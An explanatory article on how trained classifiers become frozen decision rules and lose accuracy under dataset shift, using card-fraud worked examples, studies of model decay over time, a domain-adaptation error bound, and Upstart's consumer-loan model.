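# Classifiers as fixed decision rules: how they are deployed and how they fail after training

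## How a trained classifier becomes a fixed decision rule

A classifier is a machine learning model that assigns an input to one of a set of categories, usually by computing a score. Banks use classifiers to decide on loans and detect stolen cards, hospitals use them to raise alarms about patients, and welfare offices use them to choose whom to investigate. In supervised learning, the usual method, developers fit the model to past examples whose correct category they already know. After training, the model's parameters, the numbers that the fitting produced, stay the same while it classifies new cases. A model in that state is frozen (medical regulators say "locked"). Together with a threshold, the score above which the surrounding software acts, a frozen model forms a fixed decision rule. The rule stays in force until somebody replaces it, even if the conditions that produced the examples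 change.

Card fraud detection, which practitioners have described in detail, shows every step from training examples to a fixed decision rule. Suppose a bank wants software to identify payments made with stolen cards.

### From labelled payments to a score

The bank starts with old payments, each labelled "fraud" or "genuine". These labels can be wrong. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* how a working system gets its labels. A few come quickly, from investigators who phone cardholders about suspicious payments. Others come when customers dispute a charge. Any payment that nobody disputes within a set time, such as a month, enters the training data as genuine by default, including frauds that nobody noticed.

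Next, developers turn each payment into a list of numbers, called features. The raw record holds little more than an amount, a time, a merchant and a card. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues add summaries of the card's recent history, such as average spending and the place of the last purchase, because a payment that looks ordinary can be unusual for that cardholder. The invented bank uses two features: r, the amount divided by the card's usual amount, and f, which is 1 if the merchant is abroad and 0 if not.

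Logistic regression, one of the older classification methods, adds up the weighted features and squeezes the sum into a probability of fraud:

z = b + w₁r + w₂f

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training means finding values of b, w₁ and w₂ that make p high for frauds and low for genuine payments. The error is usually measured by the log loss, which for a single payment is −ln(p) if it was a fraud and −ln(1 − p) if it was genuine, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. An optimisation routine adjusts the weights until the average loss over the training payments stops falling. The routine uses that average because nobody can compute the expected loss over all payments.

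Suppose the training routine produces b = −6, w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 1.6. A payment of four times the usual amount to a merchant abroad then has z = −1.6 and a fraud probability of about 17%. An ordinary domestic payment has a probability of about 0.5%. Many companies prefer gradient-boosted trees for this sort of data. These replace the weighted sum with the combined output of many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones, but the other steps are the same.

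A low loss on the training payments is weak evidence that a classifier will work on new ones, since a flexible model can fit the quirks of its examples. Developers therefore hold some payments back and score them only after training. For fraud detection, the held-out payments should come after the training payments, with a gap between them. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system*, a worked tutorial on simulated payments, trains on one week of July 2018, skips a week to allow for the delay in labels, and tests on the week after that. The training week contains 598 frauds among 67,240 payments, and the test week contains 385 among 58,264.

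The tutorial's first model is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Nearly all payments end up in one group. In training, 236 of the 66,734 payments in that group were frauds, so the tree gives every later payment that lands there a fraud probability of 0.35%. The tree also treats payments above 218.67 as frauds, although the simulator's true cut-off was 220. The tree learned both the probability and its cut-off from one week of examples, and later payments don't change them.

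### What the test measures

Once the threshold is set, every test payment falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. The model flags some frauds (true positives) and misses others (false negatives). It flags some genuine payments (false positives, or false alarms) and leaves the others alone (true negatives). Sensitivity is the share of frauds that the model flags, and specificity is the share of genuine payments that it leaves alone. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged payments that are frauds. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the true outcome, which nobody knows when the decision is made. PPV is conditional on the flag, which the investigator can see.

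Suppose the bank tests its model on 10,000 payments, 1% of them fraudulent, and finds a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Fraud | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 15%. Genuine payments outnumber frauds 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of genuine payments produces far more flags than correctly flagging 90% of frauds.

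Accuracy, the share of all payments that the model gets right, is close to useless here. The model scores 94.95%, but a program that never flags anything would score 99%. Even so, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

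Two further measures need no threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random fraud gets a higher score than a random genuine payment. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every fraud scores higher than every genuine payment. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about one in ten of the payments it scores at 10% will be fraudulent.

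A model can rank cases well but estimate their probabilities poorly. Van Calster and colleagues describe how ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, performed on 894 women from outside its training data. The AUC was 0.91, yet there were 23% more cancers than the predicted probabilities added up to. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, because it depends only on the ranking. But every patient's predicted risk would then be at most 1%, well below the 10% threshold that doctors often use for more extensive surgery.

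### The threshold and its price tags

Where the threshold belongs depends on what the errors cost. Write C_FP for the cost of a false alarm and C_FN for the cost of a missed fraud, and let correct decisions cost nothing. For a payment with fraud probability p, a flag costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and letting the payment pass costs p × C_FN. The flag is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

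(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this result, which allows correct decisions to have costs too. If a false alarm costs the bank $10 in staff time and annoyance, and a missed fraud costs $90, the threshold is 0.10. The threshold is 0.5, the value that standard learning methods imply, only when the two errors cost the same.

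A rule with a PPV of 15% can still save the bank money. Using the figures in the table, the 495 false alarms cost $4,950 and the ten missed frauds cost $900, for a total of $5,850. Letting everything through would cost $9,000.

Costs may also differ from one payment to the next. In Elkan's card example, approving a payment loses the bank the whole amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 15%, but a $1,000 payment once it reaches about 4%, even though the larger payment is then almost certainly legitimate.

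All this depends on the scores being real probabilities. Flores and colleagues prove that the best threshold for a calibrated model equals the cost ratio, assuming that the frequency of positive cases does not change after training. It also depends on the costs, which are partly guesswork. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), from the fraud team at Booking.com, note that some costs, such as damage to a firm's reputation, are hard to quantify.

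The ratio the bank chooses is deployed with the model and is just as fixed from then on. If the cost of a false alarm later rises from $10 to $20, the threshold should rise to about 0.18, but it will stay at 0.10 until a person edits it. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues model alerts as the riskiest payments, up to the number of cards that investigators have time to check each day. The cut-off score then changes from day to day, but a staffing decision still implicitly sets how false alarms are weighed against missed fraud.

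### Release, and the reasons for freezing

Engineers save the trained model as a file. For the invented bank, the file would contain the three fitted numbers, the order of the features, a value to use when a field is empty, and perhaps the threshold. The payment software computes r and f for each new payment, passes them to the model, gets p back and checks whether it is at least 0.10. If it is, an investigator phones the cardholder. Larger systems can choose among more actions. The one Tax and colleagues describe combines model scores with hand-written rules, and it can allow a request, ask for extra verification, block it or open an investigation. In either case, the calling software accepts whatever number the model returns.

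Organisations have good reasons to freeze a model rather than let it go on learning from each new payment. A frozen model returns the same output for the same input, so the bank can rerun a March decision in June if the customer complains. Test results describe the model in use only while it is the same model that the testers saw, and auditors also need a version that doesn't change while they examine it.

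The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US bank regulators, describes validation as generally taking place before a model is first used. Its suggestions include tests on data from a later period, adequate documentation and continued monitoring. The guidance is not binding and does not tell banks to freeze their models. But a validation report covers one version of a model, so a report on a model that changes every hour would soon be out of date.

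Freezing a model also lets a company return to an earlier version, and Tax and colleagues report that keeping a quick way to do so is a common recommendation. They describe two ways to release a new model. A company can expose it to a small group of users first and watch it closely, or run it in "shadow mode", in which it scores every case but the decision system ignores the scores. These precautions matter because a fault in a model in the payment path could bring a company's revenue almost to a halt.

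*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) reported that US regulators at the time required algorithms in medical devices to stay locked after approval, though they were already looking for ways to allow changes. Feng also explains that updates can gradually make an algorithm worse. Any approval test will occasionally pass a slightly worse version, and over many updates these small losses can add up to a decline that no single test detects.

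The alternative to freezing a classifier is online learning, in which a model predicts each case, receives the true outcome and then adjusts its parameters. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of forecasting tomorrow's stock price, where the true price is known by the end of that day. Fraud labels take longer to arrive. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams (2021)* compares learning with and without delayed labels over 100,000 cases. The delay caused longer periods of accuracy below 50%, which is worse than random guessing on this problem because its two answers were equally common.

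The labels that do arrive early are also far from a representative sample, because they come from the payments that the current model ranked as most suspicious. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore train one classifier on the investigators' recent findings and a second on the older, complete labels, and average their outputs. They retrain every day, replacing the old version with a new one that stays fixed until the next day. The practical difference between this system and one that runs unchanged for five years is how long a mistake can last.

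### The assumption behind the test

The held-out test is a guide to live performance on one condition: future payments must come from the same distribution as the test payments. Write x for a payment's features, y for its label, and p(x, y) for how often each combination occurs. This joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

In the factorization p(x)p(y | x), p(x) is how common each kind of payment is, and p(y | x) is how likely a payment of that kind is to be fraudulent. In the other factorization, p(y)p(x | y), p(y) is the overall fraud rate, and p(x | y) describes what fraudulent and genuine payments typically look like. Any difference in p(x, y) between training and use is called dataset shift, and its three standard forms differ in which factor changes.

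In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. Suppose the bank takes over a rival whose customers travel often. Payments abroad become three times as common, but a foreign payment of a given size is as likely to be fraudulent as before. This shift can do harm only because the fitted formula is an approximation. The formula is likely to be least accurate where training data were sparse, which may be where the new customers' payments fall.

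In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. Suppose the police break up a ring of thieves and the fraud rate drops from 1% to 0.2%, which is about the rate in the European online payments that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied. The remaining frauds look like the old ones, so sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But out of 10,000 payments, the model now catches 18 frauds, misses 2 and raises 499 false alarms, so PPV falls to 3.5%. The errors cost $5,170, while having no model would cost $1,800, so the unchanged model now loses the bank money instead of saving it.

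Elkan shows how to correct the scores if the new base rate is known. The bank multiplies the old odds of fraud by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones, here about 0.2, so a transaction that the frozen model still scores at 10% gets a corrected score of roughly 2%.

In concept drift, p(y | x) itself changes. Suppose thieves learn that large payments abroad lead to phone calls and switch to small purchases close to home. An ordinary domestic payment is then fraudulent more often than the 0.5% the formula gives. The bank has to collect new labels, because the old examples record the old relation between features and fraud, and reweighting them will not fix that. It also has to keep the old examples, because Tax and colleagues report that fraudsters occasionally go back to an old trick to see whether the system still catches it.

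These forms of shift overlap. By Bayes' rule, a change in the fraud rate also changes p(y | x), so what counts as label shift depends partly on which factor one assumes is constant. Real shifts mix the forms, and some start inside the company. Tax and colleagues mention a new login-screening model that stops some thieves earlier and so changes the mix of people who reach the payment model.

### Why the errors are silent, repeated and uncorrected

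Ordinary software often stops with an error message when something is wrong, but the logistic formula returns a number between 0 and 1 for any numerical input. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) says that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently" on unexpected inputs.

If another team at the bank made the merchant's country an optional field, and the software read a blank as "not abroad", the payment that scored 17% earlier would now score 4% and go through. The error would be hard to notice because nothing would crash and 4% is a normal score. Tax and colleagues warn of this kind of change, using a customer's age as their example.

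Dashboard totals may not reveal the problem either. When the fraud rate fell to 0.2% in the example above, the number of alerts dropped from 585 to 517, which could be mistaken for normal weekly variation. Concept drift can be even harder to detect. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, every thief can change methods at once and the other 99% of payments will look the same as before.

Some methods can detect shift without labels. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) presents one from American Express that builds on classical statistical process control. But no such method can detect a change in the labels that leaves the inputs the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates this with a classifier for cats and dogs. If all the labels swapped overnight while the pictures stayed the same, the pictures alone would show no sign of the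 change.

It is hard to say how common silent failure is in practice. *Evaluation Blindness (2026)* counts 19 silent failures among 36 publicly documented AI incidents. The sample is small and includes only incidents with documented harm, so it cannot show how often deployed systems in general fail silently.

A frozen model is also consistent, which makes it easy to audit but means that it repeats its mistakes. A wrong weight affects every payment with that feature in the same direction, whatever the time of day. Two human investigators will misjudge different payments, and either may reconsider a decision.

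Finding a mistake does not correct the deployed classifier. When an investigator closes an alert as a false alarm, that finding goes into a database, but the three numbers in the file do not change. A retrained version may use the finding later. If the customer also overlooks a missed fraud, it goes into the next training set as a genuine payment. Where the software blocks payments outright, nobody learns whether a blocked payment was genuine. Researchers call this problem selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for the cases an earlier decision singled out. Tax and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a control group of payments that the system approves whatever their score. This gives the company an unbiased sample but lets some fraud through.

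## Experiments on how fast fixed models lose accuracy

Researchers use time-split experiments to estimate how long a model's test accuracy will last, which a held-out test doesn't show. They train the model on old records from before a chosen date, freeze it, and test it on each later period in turn. For comparison, they often also run a random split, in which they shuffle all the records before setting some aside for the test, so that examples from the same week appear in both the training and test sets.

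The two tests can give very different results on the same data. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SEROA*, ran both on about eleven months of encrypted internet traffic. The models used the first packets of each connection to classify it as one of five kinds of service. Their score was macro-F1, the average across categories of F1, which is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV. On the random split, three published models scored between 89% and 94%. When trained on traffic from before 6 May 2021 and tested on later traffic, all three scored about 75%.

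Random splits overstate how well a model will do on later data, partly because models can learn shortcuts. Some values in a packet depend on where and when it was recorded, such as the time-to-live count, which varies with the network route. A model can learn to associate a certain count with a certain service. This works on a random split, because the test packets come from the same days as the training packets, but it may not work months later. Liu and colleagues trained their own model to rely less on such values. It scored 94% on the random split and 82% on the time split, a loss of 12 points, while the other three models lost 15 to 19.

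A model may do worse on the later examples in a time split because they are harder, not because the model is out of date. To check, researchers can train another model on examples from every period and test it on the same later ones. If that model does well, the drop comes from change over time, but if it also does badly, fresh training data would not have helped much.

### The 2022 studies and the 91% figure

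Two studies from 2022 applied time-split testing across several fields. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four model types: ridge regression (a linear method), random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. The 32 datasets covered the weather in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient sites, delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. All the models predicted numbers, not categories.

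For each of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, the researchers simulated thousands of deployments. Each simulation trained a model on one year of data ending at a random date t₀ and tested it dT days later. The result was a ratio of mean squared errors (MSE):

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

A ratio of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new. Vela and colleagues reported degradation in 91% of the pairs.

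The 91% figure is weak evidence of harm because the paper doesn't state how far the ratio had to rise before a pair counted as degraded. The figure therefore includes models whose error rose slightly as well as models whose error rose sharply. Elsewhere the paper treats a model as still accurate while the ratio stays below 2. Because the MSE squares each error, a ratio of 2 means typical errors have grown by only about 41%. Airports and stocks also supply 26 of the 32 datasets, so the percentage mostly reflects two industries.

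Some of the degradation was seasonal. In several pairs the error rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, and a neural network trained on three months of weather showed a stronger cycle, with higher peaks, than one trained on a full year. The three-month model lacked data from the rest of the year, which is a different problem from age. A worse forecast changes a fixed rule's decision only if it moves a case across the threshold.

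Vela and colleagues made loss of accuracy harder to find by choosing data without abrupt changes and models that started with a good fit. The study is decent evidence that errors usually grow over time. It also found that, on the same data, one neural network was accurate for a year and then failed badly, while ridge regression stayed accurate.

The other study did include classifiers. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, assembled a benchmark of six prediction tasks. These are the results for ordinary training:

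| Task | Measure | Training period | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of pupils in yearbook portraits | Accuracy | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use in satellite images | Accuracy | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Readmission to hospital | Accuracy | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital | AUC | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Topic of news headlines | Accuracy | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Subject of research preprints | Accuracy | 53.8% | 45.9% |

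Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%. The average drop in the rows above is about 11.5 points (counting 0.01 of AUC as a point), or 15% of the starting score.

Neither average measures how often models decay, because the benchmark included only datasets with a large drop. Yao and colleagues left out a rainfall dataset on which a time-split model scored 46.1% and a model trained on all periods scored 47.6%. They also left out a drug-discovery dataset because its drop, from 0.72 to 0.36, was too sudden, so the selection removed a very bad case as well as a harmless one. The benchmark is more useful for testing remedies. None of the 13 training methods, many of them designed to cope with changing data, consistently beat ordinary training.

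### Fast decay and future accuracy

Measured decay can depend on the date chosen to separate training data from test data, so Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, used every possible date. They divided each dataset into periods, trained a model on everything up to period i, tested it on period j, and wrote the score in row i and column j of a "drift matrix". The diagonal contains scores on new examples from the last training period, and the cells with j > i contain scores on later periods. They calculated decay by subtracting the average of the later-period scores from the diagonal average, and reversed the subtraction for error measures, where lower is better.

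One dataset was the yearbook portraits, this time covering 1905 to 2013 in one-year steps. Convolutional networks, which combine small local patterns in an image, were the most accurate at first, at nearly 93%. They and the closely related residual networks also lost the most accuracy, up to 13.9 points. A small network with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours started at about 69% and lost 7.1 points. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to accurate models relying on the sharpest cues of their period, which are the first to stop working when hairstyles, clothes and photography change. They conclude that the model with the best test score is often the least robust.

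The networks can also be compared by how much of their lead over guessing they lost. Guessing scores 50% because the two answers are equally common. The small network fell from about 69% to 62%, losing 37% of its lead, while the largest convolutional network fell from about 93% to 79%, losing 32%. The largest network was also still far more accurate on future portraits. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that model size also complicates the comparison, since the smallest versions of several designs decayed less than the larger ones.

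In their second dataset, 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, fast decay sometimes changed which model was the better choice. The models predicted a review's star rating from its text. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, had among the lowest errors at first, but their errors grew fastest. When trained on only the first half of 2014, they did worse on later reviews than simple networks that ignore word order. When trained on data up to mid-2017, they did slightly better than the simple networks. A company that expects to leave a model unchanged for years should therefore test candidates on data from years after the training date and choose the one with the lowest error there, rather than the one whose error grows least.

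### What retraining restores

The steepest decline among the 2026 studies comes from a side experiment in *From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026), a paper mainly about how AI companies and online forums could exchange questions. For their simulations, Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat trained BERT, a language model, to predict whether a forum question will attract many views. They trained it on three months of questions from five Stack Exchange sites, including Stack Overflow, and tested it every week for the next 52 weeks.

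The frozen classifier's AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, so by the end the classifier ranked unpopular questions above popular ones more often than not. Topics absent from the training data would only push the AUC towards 0.5, so some features that had predicted popularity probably came to predict unpopularity.

Fono and colleagues also ran a version that they retrained every 13 weeks on all the data so far. Its AUC rose to about 0.80 at each retraining and was otherwise mostly between 0.65 and 0.70. Retraining prevented the collapse, but much of each gain disappeared within the quarter. Part of the gain may also come from having more training data rather than newer data, because each retraining added three months of examples. The experiment covers one classifier over one year, so it doesn't show how fast classifiers decline on other tasks.

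Retraining helped a fraud detector much less. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) used a public dataset of about 590,000 transactions, training the detector on the earliest 60% and dividing the rest into four consecutive windows. The detector was an isolation forest, which learns without labels. It splits the data at random and flags the transactions that are easiest to separate from the others, assuming that frauds are unusual. Its F1 score was already low in the first window, at 0.27, and fell to 0.20 in the last.

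Ozechi then trained a new isolation forest on each of the four windows. The new models scored 6% to 10% higher than the original in relative terms, but the best of them still reached only 0.22 in the last window. Every model declined from the first window to the last, even the one trained on the last window, so the models' age can't explain the decline. The later frauds must have been harder for this kind of detector to find, and training on newer data doesn't solve that problem. Changes in the fraud rate may have contributed, because F1 tends to fall when fraud is rarer, but the rate rose again in the last window while F1 stayed low.

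Updating a model can also make it worse. After their time-split test, Liu and colleagues kept training the classifiers in a simulated mobile network. True labels were not available, so the models learned from measurements of users' connection quality, which depend on radio conditions as well as on the classifier's output. Their own model improved on held-out traffic, but the three older ones got worse.

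Giving recent data more weight also has mixed results. Yao and colleagues tested a method that trains on one period after another, so that the latest examples have the most influence. It did better than ordinary training on three of their six tasks and worse on the other three, scoring almost ten points lower both on classifying satellite images and on predicting deaths in hospital. Vela and colleagues point out that a long training history may contain outdated examples, while a short one may miss part of the seasonal cycle.

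None of these studies measured how often retraining helps across a broad sample of deployed models. The results suggest that retraining is likely to help when new labels are accurate and arrive soon, and when the new examples contain a pattern the model can learn.

### A bound on the loss, and why it is not a guarantee

It would be useful to know before deployment how much accuracy a frozen model could lose. The standard theoretical answer is a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues published in 2010 in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to a classifier h with two possible answers, from a family H of classifiers (all decision trees of a certain size, for instance). Call the old data S, for source, and the new data T, for target. Then

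ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The term on the left, ε_T(h), is the error rate on the new data, which the bank in the fraud example wants to know. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the error rate on the old data, which a held-out test estimates.

The middle term, ½ d(S, T), measures how much the inputs have changed in ways that matter to this family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. The term is the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs in H, and estimating it requires no labels.

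The last term, λ, is the lowest total error on the old and new data that any single classifier in H could achieve. It is small if one rule works well in both periods and large if the relation between input and outcome has changed so much that no rule fits both.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on a new case, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on new data. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on old data plus ½ d(S, T), by the definition of d. They can disagree on old data only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ.

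If the old error rate is 5%, the middle term is 10% and λ is 3%, the error rate on new data is at most 18%. It may well be lower, since the inputs can change a lot without making the classifier less accurate.

The bound is hard to use because estimating λ requires labels from the new period, and there are none on the day of deployment. In the earlier example, where cat and dog labels swap overnight, the pictures stay the same, so the middle term is zero. But any rule that is right about the old labels is wrong about the new ones, so λ is 100% and the bound allows any error rate.

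No theorem could remove this difficulty. Two possible futures could have identical inputs but opposite labels for every case. Any classifier would get each case right in one future and wrong in the other, so its two error rates would add up to 100%, and at least one of them would be 50% or more. Neither the old data nor the new inputs can show which future will occur, so the same limit applies to a model that adapts to new inputs without labels.

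Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about what will stay the same. Under label shift, Elkan's correction for a new base rate works. Assuming covariate shift rules out swapped labels only for kinds of input in the old data, so for a kind of payment the bank has never seen, either labeling is still possible. The assumption has to come from knowledge of the subject, such as how thieves behave or how rain forms, and only later labels can test it.

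### Models and tasks that held steady

Several frozen models barely decayed, and the bound helps to explain some of them. Ozechi also trained a random forest on the same transactions, this time with the fraud labels. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had shifted significantly in each later window, but the random forest's AUC did not drop significantly in any of them. A separate test detected no change in the relation between features and fraud. This is the favourable case, in which the inputs change but one rule still fits both periods. The isolation forest had no such rule because it learned to identify unusual transactions rather than fraudulent ones. The comparison isn't exact, since AUC is less sensitive than F1 to a change in the fraud rate.

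The rainfall data that Yao and colleagues excluded may be a similar case. The model predicted rain from 123 weather measurements, and the physics connecting those measurements to rain doesn't change from month to month. But the test covered only the four months after training, which is too short to show slow decay.

Broad pretraining can also protect a model, but the evidence overstates how much. In Holzinger and Colletti's third task, sorting preprints from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects, most models had an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98 at first and lost only about 0.03 on future papers. The models trained for the task all used the output of RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019. A classifier "trained up to 2005" therefore started from a model that had already learned the vocabulary of later years, which would not have been available to a real classifier from 2005.

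Sometimes a model seems stable because the first data it was tested on were hard to classify. Of the 21 models that Holzinger and Colletti trained on yearbook portraits up to 1978, 18 scored higher on later years than on 1978. The largest convolutional network's score rose from 86% to 91%. The same design scored 97% on portraits from 1944 when trained only on portraits up to that year, so the 1978 portraits were probably difficult to classify.

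A model's stability on one task is weak evidence of its stability on another. DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model, had the smallest decay of all the models on Amazon reviews but one of the two largest on preprints.

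## Upstart's loan model in a changing economy

Most of those experiments left a model unchanged for months or years. Upstart, an American company whose software decides on loans for more than 100 banks and credit unions, replaces its model several times a year. Its default forecasts have still been too high at some times and too low at others, because the economy can change borrowers' risk before the change shows up in repayment records.

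### From predicted risk to a loan offer

Upstart's model estimates the risk of personal loan applicants from thousands of variables, including education and work history as well as the usual credit record. According to Upstart (2026), the model aims to predict, for every month of the loan, how likely the borrower is to be up to date, behind on payments or in default, and how likely they are to move between these states.

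The lender then turns the risk into a price. Suppose an investor wants to earn 8% on a one-year loan and recovers nothing from borrowers who default. With a default probability of p, the interest rate r must satisfy

(1 − p) × (1 + r) = 1.08

so a borrower with a 5% risk pays 13.7% and a borrower with a 10% risk pays 20%. Real borrowers repay in monthly instalments over several years, which complicates the sum but not the principle. Above some level of risk, the necessary rate is higher than the lender is willing or allowed to charge, and the applicant gets a refusal.

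The choice of model can determine whether someone with a poor credit score gets a loan. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) compared Upstart's decisions with those of a more traditional model, which Upstart had developed in coordination with a US consumer regulator. The traditional model would have refused more than 30% of the borrowers with scores below 680 who got a loan through Upstart. Carmichael worked for Upstart, and the company supplied the data.

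The correct label for a loan takes a long time to arrive. The bank in the fraud example could call a payment genuine after a month without a dispute, but a borrower with a five-year loan can pay on time for three years and then stop. Even after a first missed payment, a default takes another three to five months. A lender that waits for complete labels learns only from loans it made years ago, perhaps in a different economy. Upstart shortens the wait by learning from each monthly payment, including late ones.

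Upstart also updates the model often. It launched two major new versions in the last three months of 2025 alone, according to its *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call* (2026). One of them added data on loans that past applicants had taken elsewhere, since Upstart's own records don't show how people it refused would have repaid. The model is fixed only between versions, but each loan keeps the interest rate it started with. If one version underestimates a borrower's risk, the next version can't raise the rate on that loan, and the investor bears the extra risk until the borrower repays or defaults.

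### Good ranking, bad forecasts

In 2020 the US government introduced large stimulus programmes, and defaults fell on most kinds of loan. When the stimulus ended in late 2021, defaults rose again. Paul Gu, one of Upstart's founders, recalled on an Upstart podcast that in mid-2021 every type of borrower was doing better than expected, and that a year later almost every type was doing worse. Some loans Upstart had already priced were now likely to default more often than it had forecast.

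Some investors and lenders cut back or paused, and in August 2022 Upstart told shareholders to expect revenue to fall by 25% from one quarter to the next. The same day, its chief executive defended the model in *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (Girouard, 2022), arguing that it still separated good borrowers from bad ones and that the economy had changed everyone's risk at once. He cited a table of default rates for almost two million loans. Defaults rose steadily with Upstart's risk grade among people with similar credit scores, while the credit score made relatively little difference among people with the same grade.

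The comparison probably makes the model look better than it is, because it covers only loans that went through Upstart. Someone with a poor credit score was likely to get one only if the other variables looked good, and that selection weakens the link between credit score and default. Even so, defaults rose steadily from the safest grade to the riskiest, which is decent evidence that the ranking worked.

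Girouard also gave figures by cohort, meaning all the loans made in one quarter. They are company forecasts, which Upstart calculated in the summer of 2022:

| Loans made from 2018 to 2021 | Company forecast |
|---|---|
| Kept by banks and credit unions | Every cohort meets or beats its target return |
| Sold to institutional investors | 12 cohorts beat their target, 5 fall short |
| All loans, with equal sums in every cohort | 9.8% a year, against a target of about 8% |

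Many of these borrowers still had years of payments to make, so Upstart had to assume what they would pay. The counts in the second row add up to 17, although those four years have only 16 quarters. The 9.8% also weights every cohort equally, but an investor may have bought far more in 2021, Upstart's record year for revenue at the time. If the five weak cohorts were the latest ones, as the timing of the stimulus suggests, such an investor could expect less than 9.8%.

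Girouard was right that ranking borrowers and predicting the level of defaults are separate tasks, but investors need both. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans to people with a predicted risk of 5% and 1,000 to people with a predicted risk of 10%, at the interest rates worked out above. A recession then doubles everyone's odds of default, the odds being p / (1 − p). A probability of p becomes

p′ = 2p / (1 + p)

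| | As predicted | After the odds double |
|---|---|---|
| Default risk, safer group | 5% | 9.5% |
| Default risk, riskier group | 10% | 18.2% |
| Defaults among the 2,000 loans | 150 | 277 |
| AUC | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Return on loans to the safer group | 8% | 2.9% |
| Return on loans to the riskier group | 8% | −1.8% |

Defaults rise by 85%, and the investor loses money on the riskier group. The model still ranks the borrowers in the same order, and its AUC is the same to two decimal places, so someone who checked only the AUC would not notice the problem.

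In a logistic regression, doubling the odds of default adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to every borrower's z, so the lender could correct all the forecasts by adding that amount to the intercept b and leaving the other weights alone. Elkan's correction for a new base rate works in much the same way. Both require the lender to know the new default rate, but the loans needed to measure it are too recent.

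### Measuring the economy with the calendar

After the reversal of 2022, Upstart built the Upstart Macro Index (UMI) to estimate how much the economy was adding to defaults. The index compares current default risk with a long-run average for similar borrowers. A value of 1.25 means the economy is making defaults 25% more common than that average.

To calculate the index, Upstart includes calendar time among the model's variables, so each repayment record has a date as well as facts about the borrower and the loan. Once the model has learned from many months of records, Upstart can change only the date for the same borrowers and loans and see how the predicted risk changes. Gu explained the idea using a "reference model", which predicts losses in an imaginary economy that never changes. If the reference model predicts that 100 borrowers will fall behind in June and 150 do, the economy has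 raised delinquencies by half, which corresponds to an index of 1.5.

A lender's overall default rate can rise even if the economy hasn't changed, because the lender has accepted riskier applicants or because many loans have reached the age at which people most often stop paying. The index is meant to remove both effects. It also uses recent missed payments, so Upstart doesn't have to wait for the defaults that follow.

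The calendar variable can't be used to estimate next year's economic conditions, because the training data contain no payments from next year. When Upstart prices a loan, it has to assume a level for its economic index, and it bases this on the latest reading. Gu gave an example in which loans are priced for an index of 2.0 but the actual figure is 1.8, so defaults are 10% lower than expected.

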